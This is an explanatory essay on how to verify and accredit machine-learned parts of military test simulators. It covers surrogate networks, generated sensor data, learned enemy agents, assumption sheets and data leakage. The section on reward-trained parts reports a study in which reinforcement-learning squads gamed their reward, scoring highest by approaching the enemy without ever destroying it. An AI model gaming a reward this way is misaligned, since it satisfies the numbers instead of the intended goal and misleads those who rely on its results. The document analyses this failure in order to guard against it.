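# Verification and Validation of Learned Components Inside Military Simulators

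## Military simulators with learned parts, and what accreditation asks of them

A military simulator is a computer model of weapons, sensors, terrain and opposing forces that runs forward in time, so that people can study an engagement without flying or firing anything. Crews train in simulators, and planners rehearse operations with them. Test organisations have a more demanding use, which is to treat simulated results as evidence about whether a new weapon works. An official body must first accredit the simulator, which means certifying that it is acceptable for that purpose. Accreditation methods developed around models that engineers wrote line by line and could inspect. Newer simulators include some parts produced by machine learning, and these methods suit those parts poorly.

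Testers use simulation because live tests cannot cover everything. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually cited as Manual 5000.102, allows for cases where the real enemy weapon is unavailable, a scenario is too large or too dangerous to stage, or the range lacks the forces to fill out a battle. Simulated runs can then produce results "for record", which count in the official evaluation in place of live data. In an information sheet on digital engineering, the Department of Defense (2026) claims only that properly accredited models can predict how a system might perform or survive.

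### Five terms

*Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Youngblood, Pace and colleagues, 2000) explains the three activities plainly. Verifying a simulation means finding out whether its developers built it right, validating it means finding out whether they built the right thing, and accrediting it means judging it appropriate for a particular use. The official definitions, in the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), are more exact. An invented missile model, written by engineers in the ordinary way, will illustrate them. It is a fly-out model, meaning that it computes a missile's path from launch to impact or miss.

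*Verification* is the process of determining that a model accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. For example, if the specification contains a table of drag against speed, an engineer verifies that part of the model by running the code at each listed speed and comparing the computed drag with the value in the table.

*Validation* is determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. The engineer compares computed flight paths with those of real missiles. A model can pass verification and fail validation, since code may perfectly reproduce a drag table that is wrong.

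The *referent* is the body of knowledge about the real thing that the simulation is compared against. For a missile in a country's own inventory, it might be radar tracks from range firings. For a foreign missile the country has never launched, it might be an intelligence estimate, and agreement with an estimate is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy.

The *intended use* is a detailed statement of the problem the user wants to solve, how the model will be applied to it, and the kind of output that matters. For example, a user might want to estimate, over many randomised runs, how often an aircraft at an altitude of 5 to 10 kilometres escapes a single missile, to help decide whether to buy the aircraft. A model good enough for that estimate may be useless for predicting where the debris lands.

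*Accreditation* is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. In the example, the authority would sign a decision that version 3.2 of the fly-out model may answer the escape question at those altitudes. Youngblood and colleagues rightly call this a management judgment, because the evidence is never enough on its own and somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable for the purpose. Under Manual 5000.102, that decision comes first, in an accreditation plan that sets the acceptance criteria and the acceptable uncertainty. Youngblood and colleagues observed in 2000 that, in practice, accreditation authorities usually stated their criteria later, and in less detail, than developers and validators needed.

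### Who decides

In the United States, operational test agencies, which try out new equipment under realistic conditions, accredit models for operational testing. Live-fire test organisations, which study how weapons damage targets and how crews and vehicles survive hits, accredit models for live-fire testing. Under the Department of Defense manual, each accreditation covers a specific intended use, and neither body may grant one until verification and validation are complete for the relevant part of the operating range. A model validated only at high altitude therefore cannot be accredited for use at low altitude.

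The Department of Defense instruction makes the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for representations of non-US forces. The intelligence agency therefore has to accept that a simulated enemy pilot represents the enemy adequately, and the test agency also has to accept it as suitable for the test.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work, oversees the most important programmes. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves the modelling strategy, reviews the validation plans and does its own analysis of the simulated results. It can also waive the requirement that a model be accredited before the runs for record. It now has far fewer people to do this work. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises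 an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. In 2025 the defence secretary ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30; the number had recovered to 45 by that September. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellations and completed tests. Staff told the auditors that they now covered weapons outside their own background and that the office had gaps in expertise, particularly in electronic warfare; such gaps matter more when the model under review is of an unfamiliar kind.

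Manual 5000.102 took effect on 9 December 2024. The Department of War (formerly Defense) showed no amendment to it in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, in July 2026. The manual may be revised soon, since as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), GAO had urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and make more use of digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that engineers keep current with data from the real one. None of GAO's thirteen recommendations deals with learned models.

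Manual 5000.102 also lists no learned model among its examples, which include physics-based models, hardware-in-the-loop simulations, threat models and digital twins. But the list is expressly open-ended, and the manual applies to any mathematical representation, including a neural network, that supplies results for record in place of required live data. The passages closest to addressing learned models are a provision for "empirical models", simplified stand-ins that help analysts understand a simulator's results, and a rule against validating a model with its own training data. The manual mentions artificial intelligence by name only as a possible aid to the accreditation work. An authority accrediting a neural network must therefore work out for itself how the general requirements apply.

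### Parts fitted to data

A learned component is a part of a simulator whose behaviour comes from data or rewards, where an engineer would otherwise have written it. Many learned components are neural networks. A network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function (a common one turns negative values into zero) and repeats this through several layers until an output emerges. To fit a network that stands in for the fly-out model, developers might assemble 100,000 launches, each with its altitude, speed and range as inputs and its miss distance as the known answer. They begin with random weights *w* and compute the loss *L*(*w*), the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the known answers. They then compute the gradient ∇*L*(*w*), which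 gives the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and take a small step the opposite way:

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here η is the step size. After many thousands of steps, the network's outputs closely match the examples, and the developers test it on launches they had held out of training. Two features of this procedure matter for accreditation. First, individual weights need not correspond to drag, thrust or any other quantity an engineer could look up. Second, because the loss is an average, a rare type of launch barely affects it, even if the network performs very poorly on that type.

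A network of this sort, trained to reproduce measurements or the output of a slower model, is called a *surrogate*. The slower model, if there is one, is its *parent model*. According to the trade report *Lockheed Lands $4.6M AI DARPA Contract*, Lockheed Martin is already under contract to create physics surrogates of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency.

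Sensor models can also be learned from data. A radar must find its target among clutter, the unwanted echoes from ground, sea and rain. Clutter is laborious to compute from first principles, but a network fitted to recorded echoes can produce new ones with similar statistics, which makes radar a good candidate. *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*, in Design & Development Today, reports that the company has a contract to apply machine learning to simulation models of existing sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons.

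A simulator must supply a camera or an infrared seeker with a whole image. In a conventional simulator, modellers build the scene object by object and compute how much heat each surface gives off. Other simulators use a generative model, a network trained on a large collection of images to produce new ones like them. These images may look convincing to a person, but that is poor evidence that a seeker would respond to them as it would to the real sky.

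### Parts trained by reward

Reinforcement learning works without known answers. The program in training, called the agent, starts from some state *s*, such as the positions of both sides, takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r* and arrives in a new state. Its policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return,

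*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent begins by acting more or less at random. Actions that tend to precede high returns become more probable, and over many trials a settled way of behaving emerges. Whoever sets the rewards decides what counts as doing well, and the agent's behaviour can satisfy the numbers without satisfying the intention behind them.

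In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026), working at the US Army Cyber Institute, trained a simulated friendly squad to attack and destroy an enemy squad of about ten soldiers. The friendly squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy death, and lost 5 if it was wiped out. To guide the early stages of training, it also earned 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and lost 0.0008 for each that took it farther away. Of five training variants, the three with the highest average rewards, between 7.75 and 8.66, killed nobody. The only variant that recorded kills averaged 2.04. Corbett attributes the failure to early convergence on a locally good policy. The reward values suggest how that could happen. If every one of the 5,000 steps in an episode counts as a decision, a squad could collect up to 10 points just by moving closer, more than the 9.5 it would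 earn for killing ten soldiers and destroying their unit.

That squad belonged to a planning aid and fought for the friendly side. A simulated enemy is called a *red agent*, and its behaviour can also be learned through training. Public programmes have trained AI pilots, though again for the friendly side. DARPA's *ACE* (Air Combat Evolution) had AI pilots dogfight in increasingly realistic experiments, and DARPA (2026) reports that one of them went on to fly a real jet, the experimental X-62A, in a dogfight. Similar training could produce an enemy pilot for a test simulator, but that pilot would need to fight the way the actual enemy fights as well as being skilled.

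### DARPA's search for fast models that carry their own uncertainty

The Lockheed and BAE contracts belong to Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a programme that DARPA opened to proposals in November 2022. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) quotes the solicitation's aims: advanced modelling and simulation, and "dominant" AI agents for live air combat among several aircraft. The combat is to take place beyond visual range, where pilots know the enemy mainly through sensors. DARPA's *AIR* describes the modelling half as creating fast, accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve automatically with more data. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Awards BAE Systems R&D Contract for AI Air Combat Modeling* explains that each half has a base phase and an optional second phase for system design, development and testing.

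The programme has reached flight testing. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent had controlled a converted F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base, with a human pilot aboard to monitor it, and that AIR would use the converted fleet for its next tests. The outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, acknowledged in the announcement that many hard questions remain about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. AIR's purpose is to develop autonomous aircraft, and accrediting its models for use in an operational test would be a separate undertaking.

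The modelling aims still bear directly on accreditation. A surrogate that gave a miss distance of 12 metres, plus or minus 3 for a familiar launch and plus or minus 40 for an unfamiliar one, would show its users where to stop relying on it. But the error bar is also a model output, so somebody has to check it against reality. Automatic improvement is harder to accommodate, because the Department of Defense instruction requires the accreditation record to identify the version of the model, and a network that developers have refitted since the decision is a different version. Its average error may well have fallen, but its error may have grown in the one region that matters to the test.

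### What the learned parts offer and what they lack

Speed is the most obvious attraction of learned parts. Estimating mission success may take thousands of simulated missions, each with many missile flights and sensor looks, which is impractical with a physics model that needs minutes for every flight. Training red agents multiplies the number of runs needed. Corbett ran a simple infantry simulator at 50 times normal speed on a single workstation, and the baseline training still took 3.8 hours to reach its step limit.

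Learned parts can also make a simulator more realistic. Recorded clutter contains irregularities that engineers would not think to include in a formula, and a good generator can reproduce some of them. Learned enemies can respond to what the tested aircraft does. A scripted opponent that always breaks left after a missile launch is an easy test, especially if the aircraft's own software trained against the same script.

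A learned component lacks the material that verifiers and validators are used to working with. An engineer who doubts a conventional missile fly-out model can read its drag equation, find the wind-tunnel runs behind it and see that they stop at, say, four times the speed of sound. That model has a designed range of validity, whereas a neural surrogate has only a loosely defined region where training examples were plentiful. An ordinary network returns a number for any input, with no indication that the input falls outside that region. Verifiers can confirm that developers used the specified network layout and training procedure, but unlike a conventional model's specification, these do not determine how the missile will fly.

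Replacing a physical equation with a learned network also weakens the case for using a simulator beyond the range of its live data. Under the Department of Defense manual, physical law may sometimes justify carrying results from one part of the operating range into another, provided that analysts understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty. A drag equation gives them a reason to expect the same behaviour a little beyond the last test point, but a network fitted only to examples does not, unless its developers have built the law into it.

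### A constructed example

Uncrewed combat aircraft are a natural example of these difficulties occurring together. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, argued in July 2026 that simulations and exercises are the next step in building operators' trust in these aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The aircraft, the simulator and all the figures in the following case are invented.

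An air force wants to buy an uncrewed combat aircraft, the *system under test*, whose target recognition and tactics rely on machine learning. A mission succeeds if the aircraft destroys its assigned target and returns, and the required success rate is at least 80%. Live flights can cover only a few of the conditions that matter, so the programme office proposes using a simulator. The simulator's intended use is to estimate the aircraft's success rate against a stated enemy force, to inform the decision to buy. Its flight dynamics and terrain are conventional, but four of its parts are learned.

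| Learned component in the constructed simulator | What it supplies | What its developers trained it on | An error that would flatter the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural missile fly-out model | The path and miss distance of each missile | Runs of a slower physics model | Enemy missiles fall short too often |
| Radar clutter generator | Background echoes for the aircraft's radar | Recorded radar returns | Targets stand out too clearly |
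| Generated infrared scene | The images that reach the aircraft's infrared sensor | Recorded infrared images | Decoys and cloud look too unlike real targets |
| Learned enemy pilots | The opposing aircraft's manoeuvres and shots | Rewards in simulated combat | The enemy misses chances that a real pilot would take |

The simulator runs 1,000 missions and the aircraft succeeds in 900 of them, or 90%. If the runs are independent, the standard error is only about one percentage point, so the result appears to be well above the required 80%. That calculation assumes the simulator is correct. If errors in the four learned parts turned as few as 101 real failures into simulated successes, and no real successes into simulated failures, the true count would be 799 and the aircraft would miss its requirement. Running another 10,000 missions would reduce the statistical error but would not correct the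 errors in the learned parts.

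## Writing down what a learned component assumes

Someone who reads a model's assumptions before it runs may catch a mistake that running more missions cannot correct. Simulation engineers call this review conceptual model validation and do it before comparing any output with the real world. A *conceptual model* is the written statement of what a model represents, what it leaves out and what it assumes. Sargent (2013) asks reviewers in *Verification and validation of simulation models* to check whether the theories and assumptions are correct, and whether the structure, logic and causal relationships are reasonable for the intended purpose.

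Experts on the real system may judge whether the equations and flowcharts make sense, which Sargent calls face validation. The developer may explain the model in detail to peers, or reviewers may trace one entity, such as a missile, through every submodel to see whether the logic holds. Analysts can check some assumptions directly against data. For example, if a model assumes that radar contacts arrive independently at a steady average rate, they can test that against recorded contacts.

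Suppose the conceptual model of an ordinary missile simulation includes the line "the air is still". A reviewer who knows that the missile spends most of its flight in strong high-altitude winds can object before anyone runs the simulation. Youngblood and Pace (1995), in *An Overview of Model and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, wanted the review and its reasons recorded before developers committed to further work. They counted the lack of an adequate conceptual model among the major causes of past inadequacies in military simulations.

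The Department of Defense's Military Standard 3022, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Models and Simulations* (2008), provides templates for four documents: a plan and a report for verification and validation, and a plan and a report for accreditation. The verification and validation report must cover the model's assumptions, capabilities, limitations and risks. *Toward a Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) Ontology* (Blais, 2008) reproduces the descriptions of many template sections. The assumptions section is for "known" assumptions about the model and its data, and the outputs section is for each output's definition, unit and range of values. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction recommends these templates and requires a list of data sources with their dates.

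Morse, Aros and Rowan (2026), in *Stop Chasing the Perfect Requirement Specification*, report that US military simulation programmes rarely produce a conceptual model, although verification and validation depend on it. Some vendors fear giving away intellectual property, and some would rather not advertise their product's limits. Morse and colleagues reply that an analyst who knows a weaker simulator's simplifications can design a study around them, whereas limits the analyst does not know about add an unknown amount of risk.

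### Where a network's assumptions are

If the document listing a conventional simulator's assumptions is missing, an engineer can reconstruct much of it from the code. The engineer can even see that the code has no term for wind. The usual reviews reveal little about a neural network's assumptions, because an expert has no equation to judge, a developer's walkthrough describes only how training went, and tracing a calculation leads through layers of weights.

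A learned component still has assumptions, but they lie mostly in the data and design choices used to train it. A network trained only on launches in still air assumes still air, even though nothing in its code refers to wind. The network's architecture, or layout, adds other assumptions. A fly-out network that receives only the situation at launch assumes that this situation determines everything that happens afterwards. The loss function, or the reward for a simulated pilot, determines which errors the training tolerated.

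A surrogate is a partial exception, because its parent model may have a conceptual model. Reviewers can start from that document and ask what assumptions the sampling and fitting added. A clutter generator trained on recordings has no parent, so its reviewers have to start with how, where and when the recordings were made. An account of a learned component's assumptions has to cover its training data, which may be the most valuable thing the vendor owns. This weakens Morse and colleagues' answer to worried vendors that a conceptual model can usually omit implementation details. Their fallback, restricted handling of the document, seems the better answer here.

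### The component assumption sheet

A workable substitute is a single page for each learned component, with every statement specific enough for an experiment to refute. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is a useful precedent, though it was written for the safety of autonomous systems and mainly about networks trained on known answers. It starts with the component's role, interfaces and operating environment, then translates requirements into terms that suit a network. For instance, "Identify pedestrians at the crossing" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

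For a simulator component, the sheet starts with the source of the training data (which parent model or recordings, and which version) and its coverage (which conditions, and how many examples of each). Coverage of each input on its own can mislead, because the data may include low altitudes and high speeds but no launch with both. Dividing six inputs into ten intervals each gives a million combinations, and 100,000 training launches can cover at most a tenth of them.

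The sheet next lists the network's inputs, with their units, and the causes missing from those inputs. Units matter because a network trained on metres will still return a number when given feet. Pace (2000), in *Ideas About Simulation Conceptual Model Development*, recalls that NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a failure to convert units. To find missing causes, reviewers can list everything that experts believe affects the output, then cross off whatever the network receives. For each cause left, the sheet records how it behaved in the training data, where it may have stayed constant or varied without anyone recording it.

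The difference matters because of what the loss rewards. Let *x* stand for the inputs, *a* for a missing cause and *m*(*x*, *a*) for the true miss distance. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training on squared error pushes the output towards

*f*(*x*) ≈ E[*m*(*x*, *a*) | *x*],

the average miss distance over whatever values of *a* accompanied those inputs in training. If *a* never varied, the network has one value of it built in. If it did vary, the network has the training mixture built in, and its answer will be wrong on average wherever a different mixture would give a different mean.

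The sheet should therefore state the loss in a plain sentence, such as "this network gives the average miss distance over training launches that looked the same at the start". It should describe rewards the same way. For Corbett's simulated infantry squad, the sentence would have been "this squad collects points, and it may earn more by approaching the enemy than by destroying it". A reviewer could have objected to that before training started.

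The sheet also lists the limits and invariances that the output must obey. A limit is a bound on the output, such as that miss distance can never be negative. An invariance is a change to the input that should not affect the output. In still air, for example, a target crossing from left to right should be as easy to hit as its mirror image. The developers also declare a range of validity, ideally as a rule that software can check during a run. "Altitude from 3 to 12 kilometres" is too loose if parts of that range contain no training launches, so the rule might also require a minimum number of training launches close to the one being simulated.

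The sheets must also agree with one another. Pace lists consistency as one of four qualities of a good conceptual model and warns about combining algorithms that rest on different models of the Earth's shape. With learned components, such a conflict can be hidden in their training data. For example, a simulator may combine a missile network whose parent assumed dry air with a clutter generator trained only on rainy days.

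### Recovering structure from a trained network

Testing the statements on the sheet means running experiments on the network itself. Sensitivity analysis is the simplest kind: an analyst changes an input and watches the output. Sargent allows for checking only the direction of the response or its size as well, and experts usually know the directions. Analysts can also rank the inputs by computing

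*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*),

where *Y* is the output and *X*ᵢ is one input. A value of 0.6 for range would mean that knowing the range alone removes, on average, 60% of the variance in miss distance. With a surrogate, the analyst can do the same calculation on the parent and compare. If launch speed matters in the parent and hardly at all in the network, the network has failed to learn something. But this method can vary only the inputs that the network has, so it will never expose a missing one.

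Conservation tests need no measurements of the real missile. Once the motor has burned out, a missile in still air can only lose energy. Its energy per kilogram is

*e* = *v*²/2 + *gh*,

with *v* for speed, *h* for height and *g* for the acceleration of gravity. An analyst computes *e* along each path that the network predicts and looks for any rise after burnout. Developers can also impose such laws during training, but this test works however they trained the network. A failure is conclusive as long as the law really applies. A pass is much weaker evidence, since a simulated missile can lose energy at quite the wrong rate and still pass.

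Monotonicity tests check that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises, and they are easy to get wrong. For example, a correct network would fail a test requiring miss distance to grow with range, because a missile fired from very close may miss for lack of time to turn.

Symbolic regression is more ambitious. A program searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that reproduces the network's behaviour, which reviewers can then read like any other equation. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried this on networks trained to predict the motion of interacting particles. They pushed the networks to describe each interaction with few numbers, fitted formulas to those numbers and recovered the force laws that had generated the data. They could prove the formulas were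 right because they had chosen the laws themselves. On a simulation of dark matter, where the answer was unknown, the formula they extracted predicted unfamiliar cases better than the network it came from. However, their networks already treated motion as the sum of forces between pairs, which made the search much easier. A fly-out network with no such structure may not reduce to any short formula.

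Other interpretability methods try to show which parts of an input produced an output. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several such methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Some maps did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines in any picture. If a reviewer of an infrared seeker saw an aircraft outlined in such a map, that would not be evidence that the seeker had learned to recognise aircraft.

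The two experiments suggest that an explanation should be treated as a hypothesis in accreditation, and given weight only after it correctly predicts how the component responds to a change that wasn't used to produce it. If a map implies that a seeker relies on the engine's heat, analysts can remove the engine from the image and see whether the seeker loses the target. An expert's judgment that the map looks sensible is only face validation.

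### Whether accurate predictions are enough

Some modellers would not write down assumptions at all. Sargent describes a position, which he labels "positive economics", that only a model's outcomes have to be correct and its assumptions and mechanisms do not matter. There is a fair case for this position, because every model simplifies, so its assumptions are false if taken literally, and reviewers may trust a familiar equation more than its record justifies. If a network has predicted thousands of varied launches to within a metre, it is hard to see why a less accurate model should be preferred because people can read it.

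Pace takes the opposite view, that the conceptual model is "the only rational basis" for judging a simulation in untested conditions. For example, drag grows with the square of speed when the drag coefficient and air density are constant. But the output of a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative values into zero, follows a straight line far enough from its data in any direction. Suppose such a network has learned drag perfectly up to some speed and continues in a straight line from there with the correct slope. At twice that speed, it predicts three times the drag at the edge of the data, while the square law gives four times. The prediction is 25% too low, and no test within the range of the data would have revealed the error.

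Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. The drag coefficient rises steeply near the speed of sound, so an engineer who fits a square law at low speed and extends it past the speed of sound will also be wrong, but will at least know which assumption to check.

Accuracy is enough if the simulator will be used only inside a well-sampled region and the test data vary every cause that will vary in use. Test simulators seldom meet these conditions, because testers use them largely for engagements they cannot stage. For those engagements, somebody has to give a reason to expect the model to remain accurate, and past accuracy elsewhere is a poor reason. Sargent also describes a compromise from Naylor and Finger, who in 1967 proposed building a model on theory and observation, testing its assumptions wherever possible, and then comparing its outputs with reality. The assumption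 sheet applies the second step, testing assumptions, to models that have no written theory.

### The sheet for the constructed missile network

The sheet below describes the neural fly-out model from the constructed example, and all its figures are constructed too.

| Entry | Statement for the constructed fly-out network | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Replaces a slower physics model of one enemy missile type | Confirm that the simulator calls it for no other missile |
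| Training data | 100,000 runs of the parent model, version 4; no live firings | Repeat 200 of the runs and compare |
| Inputs | At launch: launcher's altitude and speed, range, target's altitude, speed and relative heading | Enter feet for metres and check that the software objects |
| Missing causes | Wind (zero in every run); decoys (none in any run); target's manoeuvre after launch (no entry) | Vary each in the parent while holding the inputs fixed |
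| Limits and invariances | No negative miss distance; mirror-image launches agree; no energy gain after burnout | Check 1,000 predicted paths |
| What training optimised | Lowest average squared error, with every launch counting equally | Compare errors near the warhead's lethal radius with errors elsewhere |
| Range of validity | Launches at 3 to 12 km altitude and 10 to 60 km range, with training launches nearby | Compare with new parent runs in the sparsest corners |

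The entry for the target's manoeuvre is blank, so a reviewer checks the parent model's settings. In all 100,000 runs, the target began a 4 g turn as soon as the missile left its launcher and held that turn to the end. Someone had probably picked this as a reasonable default. The network's error on held-out launches was only 1 metre, but the targets in those launches made the same turn, so the test did not measure the network's error for other manoeuvres.

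The reviewer now runs the experiment in the table, with 500 launches and four manoeuvres for each. At three minutes a run, the 2,000 runs take 100 hours of computing, or five hours on 20 processors. In one typical launch, the parent model gives a miss distance of 22 metres against the turning target and 4 metres against a target that flies straight on. The warhead is lethal within 10 metres. The network returns 22 metres in both cases, so an aircraft that never notices the missile survives when the parent model would have it destroyed.

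Adding variety to the training runs would not be enough to repair it. If half the targets flew straight and half turned, but the manoeuvre was still missing from the inputs, the network would learn the average of 4 and 22 metres, which is 13 metres. That is outside the lethal radius, so every missile would still miss when half should hit. The developers have to make the manoeuvre an input and rerun the parent model across the manoeuvres the aircraft might choose. They could instead keep the network and declare it valid only against targets in a steady 4 g turn, but the aircraft chooses its own manoeuvres, and the air force wants to find out, among other things, whether it chooses well.

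## Getting and protecting the data to validate against

Comparing the constructed missile network with its parent model exposed the missing manoeuvre but could not show whether the parent model accurately represents the real missile. To check that, validators need measurements of the missile that the developers have not already used. Military programmes have few measurements and can easily use them up without noticing.

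### Why measurements are scarce

A live firing destroys the missile, often destroys the target drone, and ties up a test range. *Achieving Accreditation Utilizing Model Development Indices and Model Description Reports* (Peterson, Neace and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2017 Scientific Advisory Board report saying that if a missile is expensive, there may be little opportunity to flight-test it, and simulation then has to provide the confidence for a fielding decision. The weapons that depend most on simulation therefore often have the fewest firings to check it against. Models used in early design studies may have almost no measurements behind them.

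Data on enemy weapons is even harder to get, because a country may own only a handful of examples or none. This shortage makes simulation necessary, but it also leaves validators without a referent. Some measurements do not exist because they would have to come from a war that has not happened. The Department of Defense manual accepts live data from experiments, training and combat as well as from formal tests, but records of past wars describe other weapons, and friendly pilots play the enemy in training exercises.

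Existing measurements tend to come from undemanding conditions, since range safety rules out some shots and testers don't want to waste expensive ones. An older guidance note, DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, warns against relying only on "heart-of-the-envelope" data, meaning data from the middle of the operating range. A missile's behavior is much harder to predict near the limit of its reach, and launches at that distance often decide whether an aircraft survives.

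When testers cannot measure the whole system, the manual lets validators break a model into parts and validate each part and its connections, for example in a laboratory. Engineers can burn a rocket motor on a test stand and compare its thrust with the motor model's prediction. A network that predicts miss distance directly from launch conditions contains no motor model to check, so replacing a conventional model with such a network can remove one of the few ways to compensate for a shortage of test firings.

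### Who may see what

Secrecy splits the little available data between different groups. The manual covers programmes under special access controls, which restrict information to a named list of people, and it requires protection for any report that reveals a weakness an adversary could exploit. A validation report on an enemy missile model may well reveal such a weakness. A contractor's modellers may therefore train a network without seeing the most sensitive firings, and the government validators who hold data from those firings may not have seen the training data.

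Neither group can then tell whether the two sets overlap. The manual calls for contracts that give the government access to the contractor's models, results, validation reports and test data, but it does not specifically mention training data, so a programme office should request it explicitly. If the contractor will not release the data, both sides can at least list the range, date and flight number of every recording they hold, and someone cleared for both lists can compare them. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files is a weaker check because it finds only exact copies and would miss a radar track that someone has smoothed or resampled.

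Sanitising data for release can also make it too coarse to validate against. If a security officer rounds miss distances to the nearest 10 metres before passing them on, nobody can use them to check a model to within 3 metres.

### Intelligence estimates as referents

When a country cannot measure an enemy weapon, its validators compare the model with an intelligence estimate. Analysts may have watched foreign test flights, intercepted radar signals, examined photographs or recovered debris. They use this evidence to infer quantities such as the motor's burn time, from which a threat model predicts the weapon's performance. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency must validate threat models used in testing and, according to DOT&E's note, the T&E Threat Resource Activity must approve the validation report. Approval means that the threat model is fit to use given what is known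 about the weapon, which may be limited.

Uncertainty in an estimate, unlike scatter in a measurement, does not average out over repeated runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts put a missile's burn time between 6 and 9 seconds, and the modellers choose 7.5. If the true figure is 9, every simulated missile runs out of thrust too early. The manual classes this as non-statistical uncertainty and requires a quantitative estimate of it even where there are no live data. In this case the validators could run the model at 6 seconds and again at 9. If the aircraft escapes equally often in both, the uncertainty hardly matters. If the escape rate drops from 70% to 40%, a close match with the 7.5-second estimate is very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

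Validation can also be circular. If the parent model was built from an intelligence estimate and the network learned from the parent, comparing the network with that same estimate checks only whether the numbers were copied accurately. This is useful for verification but provides no new evidence about the missile.

### The training-data rule

The manual prohibits validating a model with data "used to create, fit, or train it". This rule matters for neural networks because they have enough adjustable weights to reproduce their training examples almost exactly, including measurement errors. A network can therefore score extremely well on those examples without having learned anything that applies to another flight.

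The rule is compatible with the Department of Defense instruction, whose definition of validation includes applying referent data to make a model more accurate, provided that validators use the data in the right order. The order matters because data that have improved a model have helped to fit it. Validators first test the current version of the network against a new firing. Only then may the developers use that firing to train the next version, which needs new firings for its own validation. Somebody has to record which version has used which firing.

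The manual does not define "create", "fit" or "train". These words could cover only the examples used to adjust the weights, or they could cover any data that influenced the model, including data a developer used to choose between designs. The broader reading is safer, because testing a model on data used in either way can make it look better than it is.

### How test data leak into training

In machine learning, *leakage* is a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answers it should predict, created by how the data were collected, sampled or processed. It usually makes a model look better than it is. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered 20 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found such errors, affecting 329 papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based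 science* (2023), gives the number of papers as 294. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

These totals do not give a rate for military simulators, which are not among the fields listed. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had already found problems, and they present their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. Their own case study, of papers on predicting civil wars, is more worrying for an accreditor. Every paper they re-examined that claimed complex machine learning clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method, had suffered from leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage largely disappeared. None of the errors could have been found by reading the papers, which suggests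 that a validator who receives only a contractor's report would struggle to find similar errors.

One of the civil-war papers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Radar tracks have gaps too, and a developer who fills them with averages over all flights before setting some aside for testing lets the held-out flights influence the training data. Other models receive an input they should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. A developer training a missile network on range records could make a similar mistake by including the total flight time, which nobody knows at launch, among the inputs.

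Random splitting is probably the easiest mistake to make with flight data. Suppose a team building a clutter generator records 12 flights with 600 radar sweeps in each, shuffles all 7,200 sweeps and holds out a tenth. Almost every held-out sweep then has a near twin in the training set, recorded a moment earlier over the same hillside, so a network that had merely memorised its training sweeps would score well. The sample is also much smaller than it looks. If *N* is the total number of sweeps, *m* the number per flight and ρ the correlation between the errors of two sweeps from the same flight, the effective number of independent sweeps for estimating the average error is

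*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 7,200 sweeps carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. A review on the Princeton University list looked at satellite imaging, a field with similar data, and found dependence between training and test data in all 17 papers it examined.

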